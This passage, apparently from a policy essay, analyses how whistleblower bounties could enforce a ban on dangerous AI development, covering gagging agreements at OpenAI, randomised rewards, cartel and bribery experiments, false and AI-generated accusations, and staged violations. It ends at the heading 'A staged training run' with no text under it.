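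Companies have a better chance of buying silence before anyone sues. They often pay departing employees to sign a release, a promise not to bring legal claims over what happened at work. In *Green v. Northrop* (1995), a former employee of the aircraft maker Northrop signed a release to settle a dispute about his dismissal, then brought a qui tam suit. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the release because the government had not known about the alleged fraud when he signed it. If such releases were binding, companies could pay relators to keep fraud hidden.

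The same court enforced a release two years later, in *Hall v. Teledyne*, because the government had already investigated the allegations. Another appeals court took the same approach in 2010, ruling that a former sales manager could not sue Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, because he had signed a release. But his wife and a former colleague brought their own suit, and in 2013 the court ruled that his release did not bind them.

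These cases fit the purpose of a bounty well. Courts enforce a release only when the government already knows about the allegations, and the release silences only the person who signed it. A company that buys an insider's silence before then risks paying someone who sues anyway. But insiders have to know this, because someone who believes a strict agreement is binding will stay quiet even if no court would enforce it.

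### Gagging agreements and OpenAI

The SEC tries to deal with this problem through Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over such an agreement, even though KBR had written it before the 2010 whistleblower law and had agreed to change it. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements that required clients to keep information about their accounts confidential.

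AI companies have used similar agreements. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. The shares were worth nearly eight times the median payment to a successful health care relator, and OpenAI would have spent no new money to buy his silence, because he had already earned them.

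In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's contracts. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported their allegation that staff had to sign away federal rights. Their letter said that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any whistleblower award. Giving up the award is especially damaging to a bounty scheme because an enforcer who cannot collect the bounty gains no money by reporting. Even a small payment could then buy their silence.

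Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman in August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked for permission to speak to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding protections for AI whistleblowers to the annual defence bill. According to Tech Policy Press, their amendment would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

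SEC Rule 21F-17 covers only securities violations, so an engineer who wanted to report a dangerous training run to an AI regulator could not rely on it. An AI bounty law would need its own version of the rule, which should also require companies to tell their staff, in plain language, that they can report violations and keep the bounty.

Companies could still dismiss people under a clear rule against gagging agreements. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They denied sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs, and one said the company had stopped trusting him because he talked too much to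 outside safety groups. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now expect to lose more by speaking up, and so may accept less money to stay silent.

### Keeping the reward secret

A target that knows the size of the bounty can work out how much to offer an enforcer for silence. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies what happens when the target doesn't know. In its model, an inspector can destroy evidence for a bribe but loses their wages if the authorities find out.

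Suppose a factory gains $100,000 by breaking a rule and would pay a $400,000 penalty if the inspector reported it. The authorities discover half of all false reports. An inspector who would lose a $200,000 wage if caught therefore loses $100,000 on average by lying, and will refuse any smaller bribe. A bribe that large would use up the factory's whole gain, so the factory obeys the rule.

The government can get the same result for much less by paying $200,000 to one inspector in four and nothing to the rest, as long as the factory can't tell them apart. The average wage is then only $50,000. If the factory offers a $100,000 bribe, it has no profit left. If it offers a token bribe, it has a one in four chance of meeting a well-paid inspector who refuses, and its expected penalty is $100,000, which also cancels its profit. The best mixture of wages in the model would cost about $27,000. In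 general, random wages save more than half the cost if the penalty is at least twice the gain.

The New York police once did something similar. They sent out officers disguised as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes, so contractors could no longer assume that an inspector would take one.

A government could draw each bounty at random and tell only the enforcer its size. A laboratory that offered $15 million for silence would then not know whether the enforcer expected $8 million or $40 million from reporting. This works only if enforcers can't prove the size of their bounty to the target. Insiders would also need to learn the amount before deciding whether to report, perhaps through an anonymous enquiry, and some might be too nervous to ask.

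Inspectors also differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and a factory cannot see this either. Ortner and Chassang find that random wages still help if most inspectors have few scruples about bribes, but that a fixed wage can be better if most have strong scruples. Nobody knows whether most AI staff have few scruples or strong ones about being paid for silence.

A drop in reports can mean either less crime or more bribery, so counting reports can't show which has happened. A government could instead give different rewards to similar enforcers at the same time and compare how often they report. In the model, if one mixture of rewards produces more reports while offenders' behaviour is unchanged, a small shift towards that mixture reduces crime.

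### Experiments with cartels and bribes

Defenders of bounties expect them to work in large part because conspirators distrust one another. Extinction Bounties argues that rewards for whistleblowers are especially good at breaking up criminal groups whose members work hard to hide the evidence. Laboratory experiments on price-fixing support this, at least when the participants are strangers.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome to play firms that competed in pairs. In each round, the two firms could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Each firm earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged the perfect cartel price of 9. Except in a version with no enforcement, an authority had a 10% chance per round of catching a cartel and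 fining each member 200 points.

Members could also report their own cartel. With fines alone, a member who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing. With rewards, that member also received the 200 points the other member paid.

| Rule | Pairs in a cartel in an average round | Chance per round that a member reported the cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
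| No enforcement | 96% | – | 4.9 |
| Fines alone | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Rewards | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Under the reward rule, players formed 120 cartels and reported 118 of them in the first round. Only one pair never reported. Rewards were no better than leniency at stopping players from forming cartels. Players who were not already in a cartel tried to form one 48% of the time, compared with 38% under leniency, and most of them did so to report their partner and collect the reward. But rewards were the only rule that brought prices clearly below the level without enforcement.

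Fines alone helped to hold cartels together and keep their prices high, because each member risked being reported if it cheated on the agreed price. When one did cheat, the other reported the cartel 29% of the time, despite having to pay the full fine too. An AI bounty scheme that punished insiders for their own part in a violation could have the same problem, because colleagues could threaten to report anyone who stopped cooperating.

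A later experiment, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), found that under leniency a high fine had a strong deterrent effect even when the authority had no chance of catching anyone by itself. The players mainly feared that the others would report them. This is encouraging for AI, where a government might have few ways to find a secret project without an informant.

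The players could have exploited the reward rule by taking turns reporting each other and collecting the money, much as a target might use a friendly informer. No pair did, but they could exchange only price proposals, so they had no easy way to agree on such a plan. Bigoni and colleagues note that a government can prevent such plans by keeping rewards well below the fines that the other offenders pay. Brisset and Peterle (2025) point out that the evidence for leniency is less clear in experiments that let people talk freely. Staff at an AI company can talk to each other for years before anyone has to decide whether to report.

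Bribery experiments are closer to the deal between an enforcer and a target, because one side pays the other to break a duty. In *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, Abbink and Wu (2017) offered rewards to people who reported their own part in a bribe. The rewards strongly deterred bribes when both the client and the official could report, but had no significant effect when only one could.

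The evidence on repeated dealings is mixed. *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* (Wu and Abbink, 2013), an earlier version of the work, found that rewards for self-reporting had only a weak effect among people who expected to meet again. *Three experiments on corruption* (Wu, 2017) reports that rewards roughly halved the number of bribes, both among repeat partners and people who did not expect to meet again. An employer and its engineer are repeat partners, so rewards might do less to stop their deals than to stop a professional enforcer from selling silence to a stranger.

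Ordinary bounty schemes reward only the enforcer for reporting, so a target has no reason to expose an enforcer who takes a bribe. Abbink and Wu's results suggest rewarding both sides. A government could let an enforcer who exposed a bribe keep the money as well as the bounty, and could reduce the fine for a target that exposed an enforcer who had accepted one. A laboratory that paid $24 million for silence could then still lose in court, and an enforcer who took the money would risk the laboratory confessing first.

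## False, weak and mass-produced accusations

Bounties can cause trouble for innocent companies. An engineer who wants the money might forge a log that appears to show an AI company training a banned model. Another might notice a large, unexplained order for chips and mistakenly conclude that the company is breaking the ban. Someone with no inside knowledge might have an AI system write thousands of accusations in the hope that one is right. The threat of prison may deter forgery, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. An agency can also receive more accusations than it can read, even if most of them are true.

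### Why most of the accused could be innocent

Suppose 1,000 AI projects are under way and 1% of them violate a ban. Enforcers accuse 90% of the violators and 5% of the innocent. That makes 9 correct accusations and, on average, 49.5 incorrect ones, so the chance that an accused project is guilty is

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

The enforcers in this example are fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent, but most of their accusations are still wrong because innocent projects outnumber violators 99 to 1. If they accused only 0.5% of the innocent, about 65% of the accused would be guilty. Nobody knows what the real rates would be for AI.

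When deterrence works, a larger share of accusations are false. If only one project in 1,000 violated the ban and enforcers were as accurate as before, fewer than 2% of the accused would be guilty. Investigators who kept finding nothing might then become careless when a real violation came up.

A trial would clear many of the innocent, though how many depends on the court.

| | Guilty projects | Innocent projects | Share guilty |
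|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Accused projects | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Convicted by a lenient court (95% of the guilty, 10% of the innocent) | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| Convicted by a strict court (80% of the guilty, 1% of the innocent) | 7.2 | 0.5 | 94% |

The strict court lets one or two more violators go, but it convicts far fewer innocent projects. That looks like a good trade when the fine is $20 billion. But the table's figures depend on courts making their mistakes independently of enforcers. If the enforcer's lawyer believed a forged log, the judge might well believe it too.

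### Whether it is enough to pay only for convictions

Paying only for convictions, as Extinction Bounties proposes, discourages baseless claims only if accusations cost enough to make. An enforcer who goes by average gains will make one whenever

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the accusation leads to a conviction, B is the bounty and c is the cost of making it. If an accusation takes $10,000 of work, a $10 million bounty makes it worthwhile at any chance above one in 1,000. If an AI system can write it for $10, one in a million is enough.

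Requiring enforcers to pay for the whole case, as Hanson would, raises c a great deal. *Noise Reduction*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, compares bounties that an agency runs with qui tam suits that go through the courts. In its model, the court-based system can do better at keeping good information from getting lost among bad. This makes sense, since a lawsuit costs far more than a tip. That expense also deters poorer insiders with good evidence, unless a lawyer will take the case for a share of the bounty.

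Some enforcers can make money without a conviction. Suppose an innocent AI company would have to spend $5 million on lawyers and reveal training methods worth $20 million to its rivals to clear its name in court. It would rather pay an accuser $20 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, English informers sued, or threatened to sue, just to extract settlements, although a later reform seems to have curbed the practice. The ban on payments for silence that Hanson proposes would protect innocent targets as well as expose guilty ones, if governments could enforce it.

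A competitor may gain from the accusation itself if it delays a rival's new model or frightens the rival's investors. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) describes a finding by law professor David Freeman Engstrom that business competitors often win their qui tam suits but recover little money. Engstrom suggests they may be using the suits as part of a wider dispute. Still, competitors who often win are not making baseless claims. AI companies understand one another's work better than almost anyone else, so a government that refused their accusations would lose some of its best-informed enforcers.

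### What the American record shows

Two people have sent the SEC a large share of its whistleblower tips, according to figures for 2023 and 2024 from Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* and for 2025 from the SEC.

| Fiscal year | Tips from two people | Tips from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
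| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

Nearly all the growth in 2024 came from these two people. Carlton Fields doubts that their tips were useful, though the SEC has not said how many were false. The agency may not have spent long on them, because its staff can easily set aside thousands of tips from a familiar sender. The same 12,000 tips under 12,000 different names would have been much harder to deal with.

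The SEC also barred five people from the programme in 2025 for making frivolous award claims, rather than for sending false tips. It can bar anyone who makes three or more such claims, such as requests for a share of a penalty that their tip had nothing to do with. These claims waste staff time and delay payments to people who deserve them. They do not harm innocent companies, because the SEC has already won its case by the time anyone can claim an award.

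The number of awards the SEC makes doesn't show how many tips were true. In 2025, 48 people received awards, about one for every 560 of the 27,000 tips, but the SEC rejects many claims for reasons unrelated to the tip's accuracy. The informant may have come forward only after the SEC asked for the information, or may have repeated what others had already said. Staff may never have used the tip. A true tip about a small fraud earns nothing if the penalties don't exceed $1 million. Awards also come years after the tips that earned them, so the 65 awards that Smoak reported for 2026 don't show that tips had become more accurate.

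The number of cases the SEC drops is no better as a measure. In 2025, it closed 1,095 matters without taking action and filed 456 enforcement actions, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). Many of these matters may not have begun with a tip, and an agency can drop a sound case because it is short of staff or its priorities have changed. To measure accuracy properly, the SEC could pick a few hundred tips at random and investigate each one thoroughly, and an AI agency could do the same from its first year.

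False Claims Act suits that the government declined to join have brought in $7.9 billion since 1986. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) found substantial evidence that the Justice Department considers more than the merits when it chooses cases, including its own resources and the target's identity and corporate power. A refusal to join is therefore weak evidence that a relator is wrong. But most health care suits recover nothing, as Leder-Luis found, so plenty of targets have had to answer unsuccessful suits.

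Critics often blame professional relators, who bring one suit after another. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a pro-business group, describes an extreme case in which a company existed only to bring one suit. Related companies filed ten nearly identical suits, and the government tried to use its power to dismiss all eleven.

Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, examined more than 4,000 qui tam suits from 1986 to 2011 and mostly rejected the critics' case. Repeat relators won less often than one-time relators but recovered much more when they won. Firms that specialised in representing relators won more often than less experienced firms and exposed larger frauds. These results favour a government that cares mainly about money, but they are less reassuring for innocent targets, because a relator who wins one huge case and loses nine has still put nine companies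 through a lawsuit.

The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* goes further, claiming there is no evidence that rewards lead people to make false reports. The center campaigns for whistleblowers, but more neutral researchers agree that false reports have not been a major problem in the United States. That is encouraging, but the American programmes do not offer $100 million for every successful report, so their record may not apply to a scheme that does. The cartel experiments did not test whether rewards encourage false reports, because players could report only real cartels.

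### Balancing rewards against penalties for lying

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model whistleblowing when courts can make mistakes about both the company and its accuser. An employee decides whether to report the company, and a court decides whether the company is guilty. If the employee loses, a second case may follow over whether they lied. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that the policy debate usually ignores this second case.

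In a simplified example, an engineer who knows that an AI company is innocent could forge evidence against it, with a 5% chance of fooling the court. If the bounty is $10 million, the forgery is worth $500,000 on average. Suppose that whenever the forgery fails, a second court has a 50% chance of convicting the engineer of lying. The penalty must then exceed about $1.05 million to make forgery unprofitable on average. With a bounty of $100 million, it must exceed about $10.5 million, which hardly any engineer could pay. Because enforcers, like companies, can be judgment-proof, a scheme with enormous bounties would probably have to threaten liars with prison.

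A government might try to reduce false accusations by offering a smaller bounty, but then honest engineers may stay silent. Suppose reporting a real violation has an 80% chance of success and costs the engineer $5 million in lost pay. A bounty below $6.25 million would leave the engineer worse off on average, even with no risk of being wrongly convicted of lying. Buccirossi and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that severe retaliation requires a larger reward, and that a larger reward requires a tougher penalty for lying.

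Courts can also undermine the scheme by demanding too much or too little proof. If they demand too much, employees expect to lose and never report, so companies break the rules. If they demand too little, employees report guilty and innocent companies alike, so companies break the rules anyway because obeying them gives no protection. Making courts more accurate is the only change that helps in every respect.

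Some of the countries that signed a global ban on dangerous AI development would have unreliable courts, and Buccirossi and colleagues think reward schemes are likely to disappoint there. In *Lessons from Qui Tam Litigation in the United States*, Kwok warns developing countries against copying the American system, whose success depended on features they may lack.

Judges and juries may also distrust a witness who stands to make millions from a conviction. This seems to be one reason antitrust officials at the US Justice Department opposed rewards for reporting cartels. Buccirossi and colleagues find the worry strange, since cartels involve many people, so the government could pay one to reveal the cartel and call the others as witnesses. A large AI project also has many potential witnesses. But if only two people know about a skipped safety test, the paid informant may be the main witness.

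Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes. The law professor Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, thinks people are unlikely to invent many tips for the SEC, because tipsters submit them under penalty of perjury. But a large bounty "could motivate individuals to view honest conduct as suspicious." This is a particular danger in AI development, where an engineer may see only part of a project and experts disagree about what is safe.

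Protection from retaliation can encourage false reports even without a bounty. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) studied this in *Whistleblower Protection*, using a model and a laboratory experiment. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might falsely accuse the employer of wrongdoing, because the law makes it hard to dismiss an informant. Prosecutors who know this have reason to take every report less seriously, including the true ones.

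*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) considers an agency that cannot verify reports and a target that can punish anyone it suspects of reporting. If the agency investigates only when someone reports, the target can infer from any investigation that it has an informant. The agency should therefore sometimes investigate without a report and sometimes ignore one. This protects honest informants and means that a liar cannot be sure of causing an investigation. The drawback for AI is that an ignored report might be about a project that could cause a disaster.

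### Accusations written by AI

The best evidence of what AI can do to a reward scheme comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay outsiders who found security flaws in it. In 2025 and early 2026, people sent it more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and it stopped paying on 1 February 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried other remedies first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat but not enough.

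After curl stopped paying bounties, reports at first became less frequent, as Stenberg wrote in his weekly update of 12 February. By April, however, curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, though almost none were nonsense, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *High-Quality Chaos*. About 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, roughly the rate before AI, and many others described ordinary bugs. More than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools therefore probably improved the reports more than ending the bounty did. The surge also shows that AI can flood reviewers even when no money is on offer.

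Good reports were harder for curl's team to cope with than bad ones, because the team could not ignore them. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost all his time on them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused its payouts. In an April 2026 update, Stenberg suggested that the same trend had contributed to the pause.

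Reports can be mostly accurate and still exaggerate how serious a problem is. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI scanner that reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The curl team agreed that five were vulnerabilities but considered 36 to be just bugs. An AI system writing for a bounty could similarly present a late form or a minor testing error as a serious violation of AI safety rules.

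Accusations against AI companies might not improve as quickly as the bug reports sent to curl did. Anyone can read curl's code, and a good report now often includes a small program that triggers the flaw, so the team can test the claim. An outsider cannot test whether an AI company skipped a safety check, because even a very good AI system has no access to the company's records. An AI system might be better at detecting violations that leave public traces, such as breaches of a ban on large training runs, by combining information about chip purchases, electricity use and job advertisements.

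There is less evidence that AI has affected government agencies. Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals from all sources in fiscal year 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before. Orrick does not attribute the rise to AI, and the SEC's two most prolific informants were already sending thousands of tips in 2023.

A flood of accusations could still badly weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of an AI developer, the agency followed up half of all reports, and the chance of punishment was 33%. If ten times as many reports arrived and the agency hired no more staff, it might follow up only 5% of them. The chance of punishment would fall to about 3%, and the fine would have to rise from $30 billion to $300 billion to compensate. A guilty company could cause such a flood by having an AI system send the agency thousands of weak accusations against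 its rivals.

### Ways to filter accusations

The simplest way to limit the number of accusations is to require a deposit, which enforcers would get back unless the accusation was baseless. If each tip had required a $1,000 deposit, the two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips in 2025 would have needed $12 million. But a small deposit does little to discourage long shots. Someone with a 1% chance of winning a $10 million bounty would still risk $1,000. The deposit would have to be about $530,000 to deter everyone with less than a 5% chance, and the enforcer would have to lose it whenever the target was acquitted. Few insiders could risk that much. A small deposit is still worth having, provided the government waives it for people who can prove where they work and can't afford it.

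Lawyers could filter out some bad tips. The SEC already requires anonymous informants to use a lawyer, and an AI agency could read tips from law firms with good records first. This would also help against people who open new accounts under false names, because a firm cannot quickly build a new reputation. Engstrom's finding that specialist firms win more often suggests that they choose or prepare cases well. However, if a firm received a third of a $100 million bounty, one success could pay for many hopeless cases.

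Courts can also throw out vague complaints early. Lockman argues in *In Defense of a Strict Pleading Standard for False Claims Act Whistleblowers* that relators should have to set out the alleged fraud in detail at the start. This rule would protect innocent AI companies from choosing between revealing their secrets and paying an accuser to drop the case. But it would also exclude an engineer who had seen one suspicious file and could not get the rest. A confidential tip to an agency suits that engineer better, because the agency can look for the missing evidence before the company knows about the accusation.

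The most useful filter would be a cheap check that doesn't rely on the accuser. In the example of 1,000 projects, suppose inspectors could examine records of how each accused project had used its chips. If this cleared 95% of the innocent projects and only 5% of the guilty ones, about 78% of those remaining would be guilty, up from 15%, before any case went to court. The check would work well against forged evidence and honest mistakes about a training run, but it could not show whether the accuser had provoked the violation.

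## Provoked, staged and delayed violations

A bounty can help cause the violation it punishes. An enforcer who sees an illegal training run coming may say nothing until it crosses the legal limit. An enforcer might also talk a manager into a larger run, or secretly start one and then report the company for it. An accurate court offers little protection, because the violation really happened.

### Waiting for a larger bounty

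In *Whistle Blowing* (2004), Depoorter and De Mot model the False Claims Act and conclude that it gives relators a reason to let fraud continue, because their reward grows with the damage.

Suppose a contractor overcharges the government by $1 million a month, and an employee knows from the start. The contractor will owe triple damages, of which the employee will get 20%. Each month of silence then adds $600,000 to the reward. The main risk of waiting is that someone else files first and the employee gets nothing. If that risk is h each month and the fraud has run for t months, another month's wait pays on average as long as

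(1 − h) × (t + 1) > t

With a 20% monthly risk, the employee does best to wait four months before reporting. With a 5% risk, the best wait is 19 months, by which time the government has lost $19 million.

Competition between informants shortens the delay in reporting. Depoorter and De Mot argue that competition can't eliminate the delay, because stigma and damaged job prospects keep potential informants quiet. The fewer colleagues who would risk their careers, the longer a willing informant can wait without someone else reporting first.

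The SEC pays less to people who delay reporting unreasonably, and it reduced eight awards for this in fiscal year 2025. Some of the eight may have delayed out of fear rather than to get a larger award. The reduction cannot take an award below 10% of the sanctions, so an informant can still earn more by waiting. A sole informant who reports promptly, when the sanctions would be $10 million, can normally expect the maximum 30%, or $3 million. If waiting raises the sanctions to $40 million, even the minimum award is $4 million.

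A bounty for exposing an illegal training run would probably be a fixed sum, so an enforcer would have no reason to let the damage grow, but they would have a strong reason to let the violation begin. An engineer who sees on Wednesday that a run will cross the limit on Friday would earn nothing by warning the company that day, but $100 million by reporting the violation on Saturday. Hanson concedes in the Overcoming Bias post on blackmail that an enforcer might wait for the crime.

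A government could reduce the bounty for each day an informant waits to report a violation after learning of it. This would also penalise an honest engineer who needed a month to find a lawyer, so the law would need a grace period, but a month is a long time if the training run is dangerous. The smaller bounty already suggested for proof that a developer is preparing a violation seems a better answer.

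### London's thief-takers

Eighteenth-century England paid rewards for convicting robbers, and some people responded by arranging robberies. In 1692, Parliament offered £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, about what an artisan's family spent in a year. From 1720 until 1752, with some gaps, royal proclamations added £100 for robberies in and around London. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) found in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* that judges typically split each reward between about seven people. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, about 95% of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking earned the £40 reward.

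The rewards seem to have encouraged prosecutions. The Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more defendants for highway robbery while the £100 reward was on offer than when it had lapsed, though the government may have offered it when robberies were more common. Clayton and Shoemaker complain that historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers, who hunted criminals for money, and too little to these wider effects. Few people earned enough from rewards to live on.

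Jonathan Wild, the most famous thief-taker, prosecuted as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724 and charged victims for the return of their stolen goods. He had probably organised many of the thefts himself, according to History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General*. The authorities hanged him in 1725.

In July 1754, Stephen Macdaniel's gang staged a robbery by getting two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob one of its own members, James Salmon, on the highway at Deptford, south-east of London. The two convictions would have been worth £80 under the 1692 law, and the parish offered its own rewards, according to a 1756 newspaper report that a local history blog reprints in *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (2009). A court in Kent sentenced Kelly and Ellis to death.

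They survived because Joseph Cox, the local high constable, discovered the plot. Cox later published *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*, which tells how he seized the gang's agent, Blee, and hid him where the others could not find him. Another of the gang's victims, Joshua Kidden, had already been hanged that February for a robbery he did not commit.

In 1756, the Old Bailey convicted Macdaniel, Salmon and two others of conspiracy and sent them to the pillory, where a crowd killed one of them. A second jury found Macdaniel, another gang member and Kidden's supposed victim guilty of murdering Kidden by falsely accusing him. The judges sentenced these three to death, but the authorities never carried out the sentence. London Lives, a history of the city's poor, suggests that lawyers may have doubted that perjury could count as murder, or that officials may have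 feared the gang would reveal the officials' own part in the business.

The government kept paying the £40 rewards after the scandal, and by the early 1780s it paid about 300 a year, more than twice as many as around 1750. In 1816, a London police officer named George Vaughan paid for a burglary, supplied the skeleton keys and a crowbar, and arrested the five burglars, one of whom was 13. Ex-Classics' *Convicted of a Conspiracy* reprints an account of his trial, which ended in a five-year prison sentence. Parliament abolished the automatic rewards in 1818, partly because they encouraged perjury. Vaughan's case suggests that hiring official investigators doesn't solve the problem if they still earn a bonus for each conviction.

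In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson warns that a large difference between the fine and the bounty can lead people to create crimes. If the bounty is larger, an enforcer can hire someone to offend, pay their fine and keep the rest of the bounty. Setting the fine above the bounty, as Hanson usually would, makes that unprofitable. But when someone else bears the penalty, staging an offence can be profitable even if the bounty is far smaller than the fine. Macdaniel's gang, for example, did not intend to compensate Kelly and Ellis, who would have been executed.

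Under Hanson's scheme, an insurer could end up paying for a staged violation. A client with few assets could commit an offence, leave the insurer to pay the fine, and take half of the enforcer's bounty. The insurer could deter this by making prison a penalty in the client's contract, but it would first have to suspect that such clients existed.

### Why entrapment law may not help

A company that an enforcer talked into breaking a rule might have no entrapment defence under US federal law. Entrapment means that the government induced a crime which the defendant was not already inclined to commit, and federal courts have generally refused to extend the defence to people induced by a private person. An enforcer who acts alone, hoping for a bounty, is probably a private person in this sense, even though the government created the incentive.

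An entrapment defence could become available once the enforcer starts working with an agency. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met a man at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction, and repeatedly asked him for drugs until he gave in. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction and held that the government could not disown its informer. An AI company might have a defence if the enforcer was already in touch with the regulator when provoking the violation, but not if the enforcer made contact a week afterwards. Entrapment is also mainly a defence to criminal charges, so it might not help a company facing a civil fine.

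Courts have heard consumer cases in which private people sought out violations. In *Stoops v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania considered the case of a woman who sued over unwanted phone calls as a business. A federal law bans most automatic calls to mobile phones without consent and lets the recipient claim $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation is deliberate, as the law firm ZwillGen (2016) explains.

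Melody Stoops, who lived in Pennsylvania, bought at least 35 phones and registered them in poor parts of Florida, where she expected the numbers' previous owners to have fallen behind on their debts. Then she waited for debt collectors to call. Wells Fargo called two of her numbers 85 times while looking for its own customers, and those calls could have been worth between $42,500 and $127,500 in damages. She sometimes told callers to stop, but hoped they would continue so that she could claim triple damages.

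The bank argued that Stoops had in effect made the calls herself, consented to them, and accepted the risk of receiving them. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that the federal communications regulator had already refused to create a defence against people who deliberately let wrong-number calls pile up. Stoops lost anyway, because she had wanted the calls, so they had not invaded her privacy. The court also found that she had suffered no economic injury, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Without an injury, she had no right to sue in federal court.

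This does little to protect the target of a bounty scheme. Neither a relator nor an enforcer under Hanson's scheme needs to have suffered an injury, so the rule that stopped Stoops would not apply to them. The bank lost on the arguments that do concern provocation, but judges sometimes accept such arguments. The *Stoops* opinion describes a 2015 case in which a company created fake email addresses to attract junk mail and routed the messages through two states to increase its exposure. An appeals court held that the company had consented to the harm.

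Stoops did not persuade the bank to do anything it wasn't already doing. A ban on all bait would protect careless companies and stop some useful tests, such as an enforcer posing as a customer to see whether a supplier will sell restricted chips without asking questions. A legislature could instead write an entrapment rule that lets private enforcers offer an opportunity to break the law but not press anyone to take it. An enforcer who broke this rule would lose the bounty. Whether the company should also escape the fine is harder to decide, because a dangerous model is still dangerous if an enforcer pressed the company to train it.

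### Paying people who took part

The simplest protection against staged violations is to pay nothing to anyone who took part in one, but participants often know the most. Depoorter and De Mot point out that the key witnesses to fraud and corruption are often implicated themselves. Thief-taking also relied on participants. In 1730, John Wills told a constable which men had robbed and badly wounded Thomas Dickenson. Clayton and Shoemaker found that Wills, who had been one of the robbers, escaped prosecution and received £30, the second-largest share of the reward.

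American law is meant to distinguish those who started a violation from those who went along with it. Under section 3730(d)(3) of the False Claims Act, a court can reduce the share of the recovery going to a relator who planned the fraud by as much as it thinks right. A relator convicted over the fraud gets no share.

Under SEC Rule 21F-16, the agency calculates an informant's award without counting any penalty that the informant has to pay, or any penalty on a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct the informant "directed, planned, or initiated". An executive who designed a fraud can therefore still report it, but can't earn a percentage of the company's fine. The SEC can also pay less to people with smaller roles. It reduced four awards in fiscal year 2025 because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

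The best-known payment to a participant went to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS who had helped rich Americans hide money. In 2007, he began telling US officials how the bank did it, and UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the case. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy, partly because he had not been open about his own biggest client, and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. Weeks after he left prison in 2012, the US tax authority awarded him $104 million.

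Many people found this outrageous, but a prosecutor had told the sentencing judge that the government would probably not have uncovered the scheme without Birkenfeld. The tax law bars an award only if a court has convicted the informant for planning and initiating the evasion, and he had joined a business that already existed. The False Claims Act is stricter and would probably have left him with nothing. For AI, the tax law's approach looks better. The engineers who run an illegal project day to day are the people a government most needs to hear from, and few of them would come forward if following orders disqualified them from the bounty.

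### A staged training run

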